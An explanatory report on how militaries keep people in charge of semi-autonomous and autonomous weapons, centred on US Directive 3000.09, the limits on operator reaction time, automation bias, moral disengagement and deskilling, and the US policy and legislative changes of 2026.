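# Human supervision of semi-autonomous weapons: military rules, moral disengagement and loss of operator skill

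## What it means to supervise a weapon

Many weapons in service carry out part of an attack by themselves, and militaries keep a person in charge of them. A homing missile steers itself into an aircraft that a pilot has chosen. A warship's defensive gun can find an incoming missile and shoot it down while a sailor watches a screen and can stop the gun. Supervising a weapon means choosing its target, or watching it select one and stepping in when it gets something wrong.

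The practice is several decades old. Phalanx, a gun that can carry out a whole engagement automatically, entered service aboard USS Coral Sea in 1980, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021). The US Department of Defense did not issue its first rules on autonomy in weapons until 2012, and its latest public version dates from January 2023. In June 2026 President Donald Trump gave the department 90 days to update the rules, as DefenseScoop reported in *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline passed in early September, and no new text seems to be public as of early October.

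Critics of human supervision worry that people who supervise a killing feel less responsible for it than people who carry it out. They also worry that watching a machine do a job erodes the skill a person needs to judge whether the machine is doing it well. Assessing either worry requires knowing what the supervisor does, which differs greatly from weapon to weapon.

### The steps of an engagement

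An engagement is a single attack on a target, and soldiers often call its sequence of steps the "kill chain". Accounts divide the chain in different ways, but seven steps are enough here.

To *detect* an object is only to notice that something is there, such as a blip on a radar or a warm spot in an infrared picture. To *identify* it is to work out what it is and whose it is. To *track* it is to measure its position repeatedly to predict where it will be next. To *select* it is to pick it as the one to attack. To *decide* is to give the go-ahead, considering the rules in force and who else is nearby. *Firing* comes next and includes any steering of the weapon on its way to the target. Last, someone or something has to *assess* whether the target is destroyed or has to be fired on again.

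A person usually selects a target and decides whether to attack it at the same time. Software can separate these steps by drawing a red box around one truck out of twenty and leaving the operator to approve or reject the attack.

Before a pilot fires a homing missile at an enemy aircraft, the pilot's radar detects and tracks the aircraft, and the pilot identifies it with the help of electronic aids and ground controllers. The pilot then selects it as the target and decides to launch. After launch, the missile is steered by its seeker, the sensor in its nose. Such weapons are called "fire and forget". Some of them lock on only after launch. The missile flies toward where the target should be, and the seeker then switches on and homes in on what it finds. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, calls the space the seeker can search at that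 moment the "acquisition basket". Crews have to use tactics that make it as likely as possible that only the chosen target is inside. Whether the missile hits the aircraft the pilot selected therefore depends on how well the crew predicted what would be in the basket. If an airliner has flown into it, the missile may hit the airliner instead.

A ship's close-in gun, the Phalanx, works the other way round in automatic mode. It performs its own search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment. An older Department of Defense fact sheet, *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, also lists cease-fire as an automatic function. The crew switches the mode on, watches, and holds the gun's fire if a track looks wrong. The current version also has control stations where operators can track and identify targets by eye before the gun engages, according to *Last line of defense*, a page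 by the manufacturer RTX.

The third weapon is a loitering munition, a small flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. The Israeli Harpy, in use since the early 1990s, searches for radar transmitters. Its crew chooses where and when to send it and what sort of signal it should look for. The munition then detects a transmitter, matches the signal and dives. Nobody selects the particular radar, which may not be switched on at launch.

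| Step | Homing missile, chosen aircraft | Ship's gun, automatic mode | Radar-hunting munition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Pilot, with radar | Gun's radar | Munition's receiver |
| Identify | Pilot, with electronic aids | Computer, by preset criteria | Computer, by matching signals |
| Track | Aircraft's radar, then the seeker | Gun's radar | Munition's receiver |
| Select | Pilot | Computer | Computer |
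| Decide | Pilot | Crew in advance, with power to stop | Crew in advance, by launching |
| Fire | Pilot launches, missile steers | Computer | Munition |
| Assess | Pilot | Computer, with the crew watching | Other sensors, if there are any |

A person makes a decision in all three cases, but about different things. The pilot decides about one aircraft. The gun crew decides about a situation before any missile appears, then has a second chance to decide when one does. The munition's crew decides about an area and a kind of signal, and has no second chance.

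### The three categories, and the loop

The US categories depend on the selection row of that table. The Department of Defense defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Its software may find and track potential targets, rank the selected ones, decide when to fire and home in on them, as long as the operator decides which to attack. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon system whose operator can stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

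Supervised weapons are therefore a type of autonomous weapon. A gun that picks its own targets while a sailor stands ready to stop it is autonomous under these definitions, though many people would call it semi-autonomous in ordinary language.

A "specific target group" is a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or a flotilla. A type of target, such as a model of tank, does not count, however narrowly it is defined. Without that limit, an operator could "select" every tank of a certain model in a province and leave the rest to the software, and there would be no distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. For the same reason, a munition that attacks any radar of a certain type is not semi-autonomous merely because someone chose the type.

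Outside the directive, people mostly describe supervision in terms of loops. A human is *in the loop* if a person must act before each engagement, and *on the loop* if the system acts unless a person stops it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, uses the first phrase for semi-autonomous weapons and the second for supervised ones, and adds "out of the loop" for weapons that need no further human involvement. If the operator is inattentive, a weapon with a human in the loop does not attack, but one with a human on the loop does.

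The phrases are useful but imprecise. A pilot who launches a fire-and-forget missile is in the loop but may have no influence over it after launch. Officials also use the phrases for more than single shots. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes a Pentagon official's assurance that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", which leaves open which of the seven steps count as critical. The same report describes a revision of US targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, that sets out an expected move from systems in which a human initiates actions (informally, in the loop) to ones in which AI does so "with human monitoring" (on the loop).

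The Congressional Research Service says the definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons rest mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, with technological sophistication secondary. The Harpy's electronics are more than thirty years old, yet Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues that it arguably met the definition of an autonomous weapon from the start. The Altius, a modern drone from the US company Anduril, can recognise and track targets and run a whole mission by itself. But an operator must still make the final call on each target, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, which Just Security cites. Crews who use the drone this way are running it as a semi-autonomous weapon.

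Drawing the line at target selection makes sense because that is when somebody judges that a particular vehicle, with particular people in it, is a target, and the laws of war require that judgment whatever the software can do. A line based on sophistication would also need redrawing every year. The drawback is that a bystander cannot tell a weapon's category by inspecting it, since a change of orders or settings may be enough to change it.

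The distinction also becomes less clear as time passes. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive's definition leaves it unclear whether the drones may now search the area for single tanks that presumably belonged to the group. A person selected the formation, but it no longer exists, and the software would be judging which tanks had been in it.

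### How long a supervisor has

A power to stop an attack is worth something only if there is time to use it. Missile defence at sea is the hardest case, and simple geometry gives the outline. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines and the Earth curves away beneath them, so a ship cannot detect a missile that flies just above the waves until the missile comes over the horizon. The distance at which that happens is roughly

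d ≈ 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂)

with d in kilometres and the heights of the antenna, h₁, and of the missile, h₂, in metres. The factor 4.12 includes a small allowance for the way the atmosphere bends radar waves downward; for a perfectly straight line it would be about 3.57.

With the antenna at 20 m and the missile at 5 m, the square roots are 4.47 and 2.24, and the distance is about 28 km. A missile flying at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, covers that in roughly 90 seconds. At 900 m/s, it takes about 30 seconds.

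The supervisor does not get all of that. Suppose the ship defends itself with an interceptor missile. The figures here are round-number assumptions and do not describe any real ship or weapon. The radar and its computer need 10 seconds to build a steady track and label it. The interceptor averages 900 m/s. The captain wants the collision to happen at least 5 km away, because wreckage from a closer one could still hit the ship.

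| Seconds, rounded | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From the horizon to the ship | 92 | 31 |
| From the horizon to the 5 km line | 75 | 25 |
| Left after 10 s of tracking | 65 | 15 |
| Left after the interceptor's flight (about 6 s) | 60 | 10 |

The operator has about a minute to respond to the slower missile, long enough to look at the track, compare it with known air traffic and ask a colleague. The faster missile leaves ten seconds, including the time it takes to notice the alarm. If the captain also wants time for a second shot after a miss, with 3 seconds to see whether the first one hit, the operator has about 48 seconds for the slower missile. The operator has no time to decide about the faster one, because the first interceptor would have to launch before the radar had finished building the track.

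A higher radar antenna gives more warning, but the distance to the horizon grows only with the square root of the antenna's height. Raising the antenna from 20 m to 30 m adds about 4 km, or under five seconds of warning against the fast missile. A radar aircraft 5,000 m above the ship would extend the horizon to about 300 km and give more than five minutes of warning, if its radar could detect so small an object at that range.

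A sailor has even less time to intervene once a gun has opened fire. Assuming the gun starts shooting at 2 km, the fast missile is then about two seconds from the ship. Phalanx fires 4,500 rounds a minute at such targets, or 75 a second, so it fires 150 rounds in the two seconds a sailor might take to react. A useful veto has to come before the gun opens fire.

This is why navies want an automatic mode. Under a rule of consent, the ship may be lost if the operator hesitates for ten seconds, while under a rule of veto the same delay may kill the passengers of an airliner that the computer has mislabelled. The clause about stopping an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs is easy to meet in the left-hand column of the table and hard to meet in the right-hand one, even though the sailor and the button are the same.

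### Three ways to fail with time to spare

Most attacks on land allow far more than ten seconds, and a planned strike may allow hours. Even with that much time, supervision can fail because of the supervisor. Three terms cover most of the discussion.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. People show it when they act on wrong advice, and also when they overlook something because the machine gave no alert. A supervisor is there to catch the machine's mistakes, but one who adopts its answers without checking will accept wrong ones as readily as right ones. The US targeting doctrine that Bloomberg describes cautions against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", but automation bias can lead to over-reliance even when a human is overseeing the machine.

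*Moral disengagement* is the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the mental processes that let people do harm without the self-condemnation their own standards would normally bring. An operator who thinks "the system picked it, I only confirmed" may be doing this. Operators will use a veto only if they are troubled enough by what the system proposes. Commanders remain formally responsible whatever tools they use, but the people at the console may not feel responsible.

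*Deskilling* is losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the task that would exercise it. A radar operator who has always had automatic labels may never have learned to tell a climbing airliner from a diving fighter by its track. Supervisors need that skill mainly when the automation fails, which tends to happen in strange and difficult cases. They would then take over the hardest part of the job with the least practice in it.

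The three failures are hard to tell apart from outside. The log records no intervention whether the operator trusted the label too much, did not much care, looked hard but could not read the track, or checked properly and agreed.

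## What United States policy requires

Directive 3000.09 is the US military's main attempt to prevent failures like these. Its rules govern the machine, the people who use it, and the officials who approve it for service.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) is the latest public text and replaced the 2012 original. The directive binds the armed services and every other part of the department, but it is not a law, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. An official told reporters in 2023 that the new version was "a clarification, not a major change", according to an account on the DoD ManTech website. Most of the important wording dates from 2012, though several of the changes affect supervisors.

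### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The directive's central standard requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that a commander or an operator can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most of the directive's other requirements support this one.

The wording leaves a lot open. The judgment can come from a commander rather than the person at the console, and it concerns the use of force, which is broader than a single shot. Suppose an officer studies a valley, concludes that no civilians live there, and sends a munition to hunt for armoured vehicles in it for half an hour. She has exercised judgment over the use of force even if nobody ever sees the vehicle it hits. It is harder to say whether her level of judgment was appropriate, because the directive's glossary defines "operator", "failure" and "target selection" but not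 "appropriate" or "judgment".

### Limits of time and area

The officer decides based on what she knows at launch, and that knowledge goes out of date. The directive therefore requires weapons to complete their engagements within the timeframe and geographic area that the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing.

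A hypothetical example shows why both limits matter. Suppose the munition searches a 10 km by 10 km square for 30 minutes. A lorry driving at 60 km/h covers 30 km in that time, so any lorry within 30 km of the square at launch could be inside it before the search ends. The officer would need to know about traffic across roughly 4,100 square kilometres, about forty times the area of the square. If the search lasts only 5 minutes, the lorry covers 5 km and the area shrinks to about 380 square kilometres.

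The 2023 version is stricter on this point than the Department of Defense's 2012 text, which limited time but not area. Neither version sets a maximum time or area. The limits are whatever the commander and operator intend, so a commander who intends a week-long search of a whole province would comply with this clause. Any objection would have to be based on the human-judgment standard and the laws of war.

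If an enemy jams the radio link, the weapon cannot get further input from an operator, so it has to end the engagement. Under a separate rule in the 2012 text, if a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned craft lost communications, it could not select and attack targets that no authorised person had chosen. The 2023 text omits that rule. This probably makes little practical difference, because a drone designed to choose its own targets after losing contact has an autonomous mode, and weapons with such a mode need approval from senior officials unless exempt.

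### Testing, and what counts as failure

Every weapon under the directive must go through verification, which checks that it was built to specification, and validation, which checks that it does the job its users need. It must also pass realistic tests against an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures. Testers must look for emergent behaviour, behaviour that nobody designed and that arises when parts of the system interact. For weapons that use AI, they must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms with new data. Later software changes require new tests to confirm that critical safety features still work.

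In the 2012 version of the directive, the measures were supposed to "ensure" that weapons worked as anticipated, whereas the 2023 version requires them to provide "sufficient confidence". The newer wording is more realistic, since no test programme can cover every situation in a war, but someone must decide how much confidence is sufficient. The directive sets no permissible error rate. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as avoiding all risk by never firing.

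The glossary lists human error and faulty interaction between people and machines among the causes of failure. The designers' duty to minimise failures therefore covers operators' mistakes, including attacks that result when automation bias leads operators to routinely accept wrong labels.

### Interfaces and the duties of users

Trained operators must be able to readily understand the interface, which includes the screens and controls between them and the weapon. It should make clear which actions they have to perform and which the system will perform. It must also give them transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

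The requirement to show who does what was new in 2023. It addresses a well-known source of confusion, in which an operator thinks the machine will not fire without permission when it is about to fire. A console could meet all three requirements and still display an airliner as a hostile missile. The directive also calls for technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain, but an audit helps mostly before or after an attack. The directive sets no minimum time for the operator to react, so designers of supervised autonomous weapons have to work out how many seconds an operator needs to prevent unacceptable damage.

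The directive also requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement, which are the orders that set out when troops may use force. The senior officers who command US operations must also use each weapon in line with its design, testing and approval, and with the training provided for it. They may not modify a semi-autonomous weapon to choose its own targets, or use it that way, unless the new use falls under an exemption or has the required approval. This rule prevents a local commander from changing a weapon's category on his own authority by changing its settings.

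### Training

Training is the only part of the directive that directly addresses loss of skill. The under secretary of defense for personnel and readiness sets training policy for individuals and for units and staffs that train together. The armed services and Special Operations Command, which runs the military's special forces, are responsible for most of the training.

They have to write doctrine for each weapon, meaning the standing guidance on how to fight with it, along with more detailed tactics and procedures. They must then certify that operators have trained in the system's capabilities, doctrine and procedures, so that operators can exercise appropriate judgment and use the weapon carefully and lawfully. Finally, they must review the training, procedures and doctrine "periodically" to ensure that operators and commanders understand how the system's autonomy works and what its limits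 are under realistic conditions, including when an enemy is trying to fool it.

Including commanders is sensible because a commander may make the most important decision about a weapon hours before anyone sits down at the console. Realistic conditions also matter, because an operator who has trained only on clean radar pictures may come to assume that the labels are always right.

These duties only partly protect operators' skill. A radar operator could earn her certificate and then spend three years watching a system that labels tracks correctly. The directive does not make her certificate expire, and the periodic review covers the course she took without requiring anyone to retest her. The directive also sets no interval for the review, so a service could review its training every year or every ten years.

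Training must teach operators how the machine works and what its limits are, but the directive does not require practice with the automation switched off or a minimum number of hours doing the task by hand. The services may impose such requirements themselves. If they do not, an operator could comply with the whole directive and know that labels are sometimes wrong, yet lose the ability to read a track without them and so fail to catch a bad one.

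### Responsibility without psychology

Neither version of the directive mentions moral disengagement or any similar process. The closest provisions require people to use the weapons with appropriate care. In the 2023 version, they also apply the department's ethical principles for AI, under which personnel remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.

Those provisions settle who answers for an attack, but they do not require anyone to find out whether operators feel answerable, or to design the work so that they do. Failure under the directive means an "unintended engagement", which is an attack on people or objects that the commanders or operators did not intend as targets, and includes unacceptable collateral damage. An operator who approves forty intended and lawful targets in an hour, and has stopped caring about any of them, has not caused a failure by this definition.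 The problem would become visible under the directive only once indifference led to a wrong or excessive attack.

Senior officials can approve a weapon without any evidence about how supervising it affects the supervisor's conscience. One could argue that psychology does not belong in a weapons directive, and that discipline, leadership and medical care already deal with troops' state of mind. That is a reasonable division of labour.

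### Senior review, step by step

Some autonomous weapons need approval from top officials twice. Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are exempt from this senior review, as are certain defensive and non-lethal systems. The organisation that wants the weapon generally has to decide first whether it needs review, because that organisation must submit it. If officials decide that an exemption applies, department guidance must require them to document that decision.

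The first approval comes before formal development. In large programmes, this starts at Milestone B, when the department commits itself to engineering a product; in others, it starts after the preliminary design review. The second approval comes before fielding, which means making the weapon available for operational use. Prototypes also need the second approval if troops will use them in operations.

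| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for research and engineering, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations have shown that the interface, doctrine and training allow for it |
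| Time and area | The design keeps to the intended limits, or ends the engagement or gets operator input | No separate item |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and the plan for using it account for the risk | No separate item |
| Failures | The design minimises their likelihood and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in environment, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can correct bad behaviour quickly |
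| Training | No separate item | Adequate, periodically reviewed, and in use by operators and commanders |
| Interface | No separate item | Understandable, with status feedback and procedures for switching functions on and off |
| AI policy | Plans exist to follow it | Deployment and use follow it |
| Law | Preliminary legal review complete | Legal review complete |

Officials rightly need more evidence at the stage shown in the second column, because by then there is a weapon to test. This is also the only stage of the review at which they have to consider training. The department may already have spent several years and a great deal of money on the system, so refusing approval because the operators' course is inadequate would be awkward.

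A weapon that has passed review needs a new one if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. The policy gives no numerical test for "substantially", so when a weapon's software changes every few weeks, someone has to decide with each update whether the weapon needs another review.

The 2023 version added a working group to help with these decisions. Its members include lawyers, testers and representatives of the Joint Staff, and it can advise a service on whether a weapon needs review. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who worked on the revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the group assembles the information but senior officials still make the decision. Outside experts told the publication that the new version turned a vague process into one that programme managers could follow, without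 adding major limits. One of them, Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, thought the aim was to tell commanders and project managers that they could go ahead.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the three under secretaries or the vice chairman can ask the deputy secretary of defense for a waiver. Section 1061 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to notify Congress about waivers.

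The 2023 waiver clause drops the 2012 exception that kept the legal review from being waived. This loosens the policy less than it appears to, because a waiver covers only the senior review. Another part of the directive requires the services to conduct their own legal review, follow the testing rules, certify operators and meet the human-judgment standard. A waiver removes the senior officials' check that these requirements have been met, but the requirements still apply.

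Outsiders know little about how the review process works in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the department would not discuss its reviews in any detail when a reporter asked over several months in 2023. Published decisions, even without technical details, would show what officials consider an appropriate level of judgment.

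### Why no human in the loop is necessary

The US defence department's Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, and the phrase does not appear in it. The directive contains a procedure for approving autonomous weapons. It does not require a human *on* the loop in every case either, since officials may approve an autonomous weapon that nobody can stop after launch. US officials still often say that a human is always in the loop, and in June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that the department affirms this in the directive for its autonomous capabilities.

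The official's statement is true only if switching a weapon on or deciding to launch it counts as being in the loop. By that definition, almost every weapon, including a landmine, has a human in the loop.

The US government has long defended a flexible standard, arguing that the right amount of human judgment varies with the weapon, the setting and the software's function. Requiring a person to approve every shot could be fatal to a ship under missile attack, where careful decisions about when to switch on the automatic mode may protect people better. The same requirement would do little harm in a planned strike. Horowitz makes a different argument in the NOTUS article, saying that the drafters wrote the 2023 text so that it could adapt to new technology. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, says in the same article that a policy on AI may be out of date six months after it is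 written.

Human Rights Watch has criticised the standard for leaving "appropriate" undefined. It also regards judgment as weaker than control, because a person can form a sound opinion about an attack without being able to direct or stop it. The organisation wants states to require "meaningful human control", and it campaigns for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons because a defence ministry can revise or waive its own policy.

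"Meaningful" needs as much interpretation as "appropriate", so substituting it would not settle hard cases. A strict in-the-loop rule would not guarantee judgment either, because an operator with automation bias can approve every target that the software proposes. But Human Rights Watch is right that the US standard is hard to hold anyone to. Flexible legal standards usually become clearer as courts or officials apply them in public. The department applies this one in private, so outsiders cannot say with confidence what would violate it.

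### New orders in 2026

Since January 2026 the administration has pushed for faster use of military AI. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring companies that sell AI models to the Pentagon to accept "any lawful use" of them, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to remove safeguards from its contract against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March with coercive measures that Liang calls unprecedented for a prominent US technology company.

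The dispute was partly about who sets the limits. Directive 3000.09 permits fully autonomous weapons once the right officials have approved them, so a supplier's contract that rules them out is stricter than the government's own policy. By 1 October a US appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, according to a headline on the page of C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). The Vanguard USA, a little-known outlet, reported in *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* that Anthropic then asked the full court to rehear the case.

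The unpublished targeting doctrine that the military approved in April forecasts AI acting under human monitoring. According to Bloomberg, its new chapter on the future of targeting also says that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The chapter acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and a need for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but the doctrine does not supply them. The revision also adds material on reducing harm to civilians. A Joint Staff spokesperson attributed the changes to a process that took several years.

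A forecast in a doctrine does not authorise a weapon, and an autonomous weapon would still have to satisfy Directive 3000.09. But the directive may never cover much of the software that the doctrine concerns, because since 2023 it has expressly excluded systems that are not weapon systems. For example, a decision-support system may rank a hundred buildings as targets but not fire at any of them. If it falls outside the directive, the rules on interfaces, operator certification and testing do not apply to it, even though its operators may be as prone to automation bias as a gun crew. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, proposes treating a software-driven kill chain as a weapon system, which would bring more of this software under the rules.

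The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the department 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year after that. CSIS says this puts the directive on a fixed schedule for the first time. The new text must also fit the memorandum's wider policy, parts of which may conflict. Agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum doesn't use the phrase "human judgment", but it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action when needed, which is close to a definition of supervision.

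Two other provisions are relevant to supervision. One requires a training curriculum so that personnel can use AI according to the rules and understand its capabilities and limitations. This could help against automation bias, but like the directive's training rules, it concerns knowledge of the machine. The other requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with limited exceptions. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, interprets this as a measure against companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

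Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum. He argued that a hurried revision could lead to attacks on US troops, allies or civilians, and that an adversary might trick a poorly tested weapon into such an attack so that the host country would expel US forces. He also asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by targeting recommendations from decision-support software. The 90 days ended on 3 September. As of early December 2026, there seem to be no reports that the department has issued the update, so the January 2023 text remains the latest public version. A revision could exist without publicity, as the targeting doctrine did for about two months.

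### What Congress may add

Congress could turn parts of the directive into law, which the department could not rewrite by itself. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a text for the fiscal 2027 defence authorization act, the annual law that sets defence policy. According to Liang, the bill would require appropriate levels of human judgment and put the existing review process into statute. It would also require systems to let people supervise them, intervene and take manual control, to give their controllers adequate data, and to record how they select targets.

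Those requirements are more specific than anything in the current standard, though NOTUS points out that the bill still does not detail what human judgment would look like. The Senate text would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This would be valuable because when an operator uses a veto in time, there is usually no accident to investigate. The bill would give an important role to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two thirds.

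Another section of the bill, from Senators Mark Kelly, a Democrat, and Tom Cotton, a Republican, would order the Pentagon to assess how AI use affects "the maintenance and retention of essential warfighter skills". This addresses deskilling far more directly than the directive does, because the directive's drafters assumed that training and its periodic review would keep operators competent.

The House committee's version is less detailed and would defer more to the Pentagon. It would tell the department to update its directive while considering many of the same issues. In mid-November Congress still had to negotiate and pass a common text, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine expected the authorization act and the defence spending bill to "get resolved at the same time". Democrats won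 both chambers in November and take control on 3 January 2027. Jack Reed, one of the two senators whose proposal the Senate text largely follows, is in line to chair the Senate committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Supporters of the stricter language may therefore get another chance if it fails this year.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced a new four-star command for autonomous and robotic weapons on 30 September. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, 2026). Vincent reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) that a memo of 30 November sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and a date of 1 October 2027 for the command's first operational capability. The mission statement Vincent quotes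 is about building cheap unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers.

Sources disagree about whether a new combatant command must be authorized by statute. Vincent writes that it must. Greenberg Traurig writes in *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) that the president can create the command under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, but that its planned budget and purchasing powers may need legislation.

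The new command could change who trains supervisors. Its planners want "service-like authorities". Special Operations Command already has similar powers, and the directive gives it the same training and certification duties as the services. An updated directive might do the same for the new command. The memo also set 4 December as the date for instructing the services on career fields in robotics. A dedicated career field could keep experienced people with these weapons for years, although their skill would still depend on how often they practised the work that the software normally does.

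### How closely projects follow the guidelines

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published survey results on 14 October 2026. It had asked ten officials about ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The projects included tools for identifying targets, processing surveillance and helping with tactical decisions. Four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI, which date from a 2021 memo. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously once it was in use.

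Ten projects are too few to support an estimate for the whole department. Even if the GAO had chosen them at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. The answers are also the officials' own accounts. Some projects were at an early stage, and most had taken at least initial steps towards following the tenets. The tenets are guidance and do not have the force of the directive, so a project can depart from them without breaking a binding rule.

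The GAO also found, without relying on that sample, that the department's responsible AI division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 and that its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). By April 2026 the department had not completed 29 of the 64 efforts in its Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway. Directive 3000.09 requires AI-enabled weapons to be consistent with that document, and the officials who conduct senior reviews must check that they are.

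## How the rules treat weapons already in service

Few weapons already in use by US forces need review by the senior officials who review autonomous weapons. In 2019, about seven years after the directive first took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had needed a senior review. Either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for one, or the deputy secretary had waived it for those that did. When campaigners asked about the review record in early 2023, officials said they could not comment on specific weapons.

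The directive does not apply to mines, unguided bombs and shells, or munitions that an operator steers by laser or wire. It also excludes cyber weapons because other policies govern them, Michael Horowitz told reporters (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*). A sea mine therefore needs no approval as an autonomous weapon, even though it detects a ship and explodes without anyone watching or choosing the target. The directive covers most other guided weapons, but most of these fall under one of four exemptions from senior review.

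### Weapons whose operators choose the target

A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt if it has no mode designed to work autonomously. The AIM-120 AMRAAM, the standard US radar-guided air-to-air missile, is an example. The pilot chooses a target aircraft, and the missile's own radar guides it for the last part of the flight. The directive's definition of semi-autonomous weapons expressly includes fire-and-forget and lock-on-after-launch missiles like this one.

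The classification depends on the tactics that keep other aircraft out of the seeker's acquisition basket. A pilot who fired the same missile at whatever its seeker found first would be using it as an autonomous weapon. The directive does not specify how likely the seeker must be to find the right target, and in a crowded sky even the best tactics may leave a fair chance of hitting the wrong aircraft.

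The operator of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, flies it by remote control for most of the mission and gives up control in the final dive. According to Just Security, earlier versions could keep pursuing a selected target after the data link failed. That would have satisfied the 2012 rule on lost communications, because the operator had already chosen the target. A munition that abandoned that target and searched for another would have broken the rule.

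A munition designed to do that would still lose this exemption under the 2023 directive. But because the revision dropped the rule, designers now have to work that out from the definitions.

### Guns and missiles that defend crews and bases

The second exemption is for operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend against "time-critical or saturation attacks", which come too fast or in too great a number for anyone to approve each shot. The weapon must protect a staffed installation or a crewed platform, such as a ship, and may select only materiel (military equipment) as targets.

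Phalanx in automatic mode fits this description closely. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reports that armies also use it on land to protect bases from rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs. The shells Phalanx fires self-destruct in the air so that fewer fall on people nearby.

Aegis, the US Navy's system for linking a ship's radars to its missiles, and the Army's Patriot air defence missile also have automatic modes for defending against large salvos. Breaking Defense lists both as exempt, drawing on an interview with Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security. Patriot fits the exemption for "local defense" less clearly than Phalanx does, because it covers a larger area. Bode and Watts put Patriot's range against ballistic missiles at 20 km. A circle of that radius covers about 1,260 square kilometres, a hundred times the area covered by a gun that opens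 fire at 2 km. The larger area is more likely to contain friendly or civilian aircraft, and Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft in 2003.

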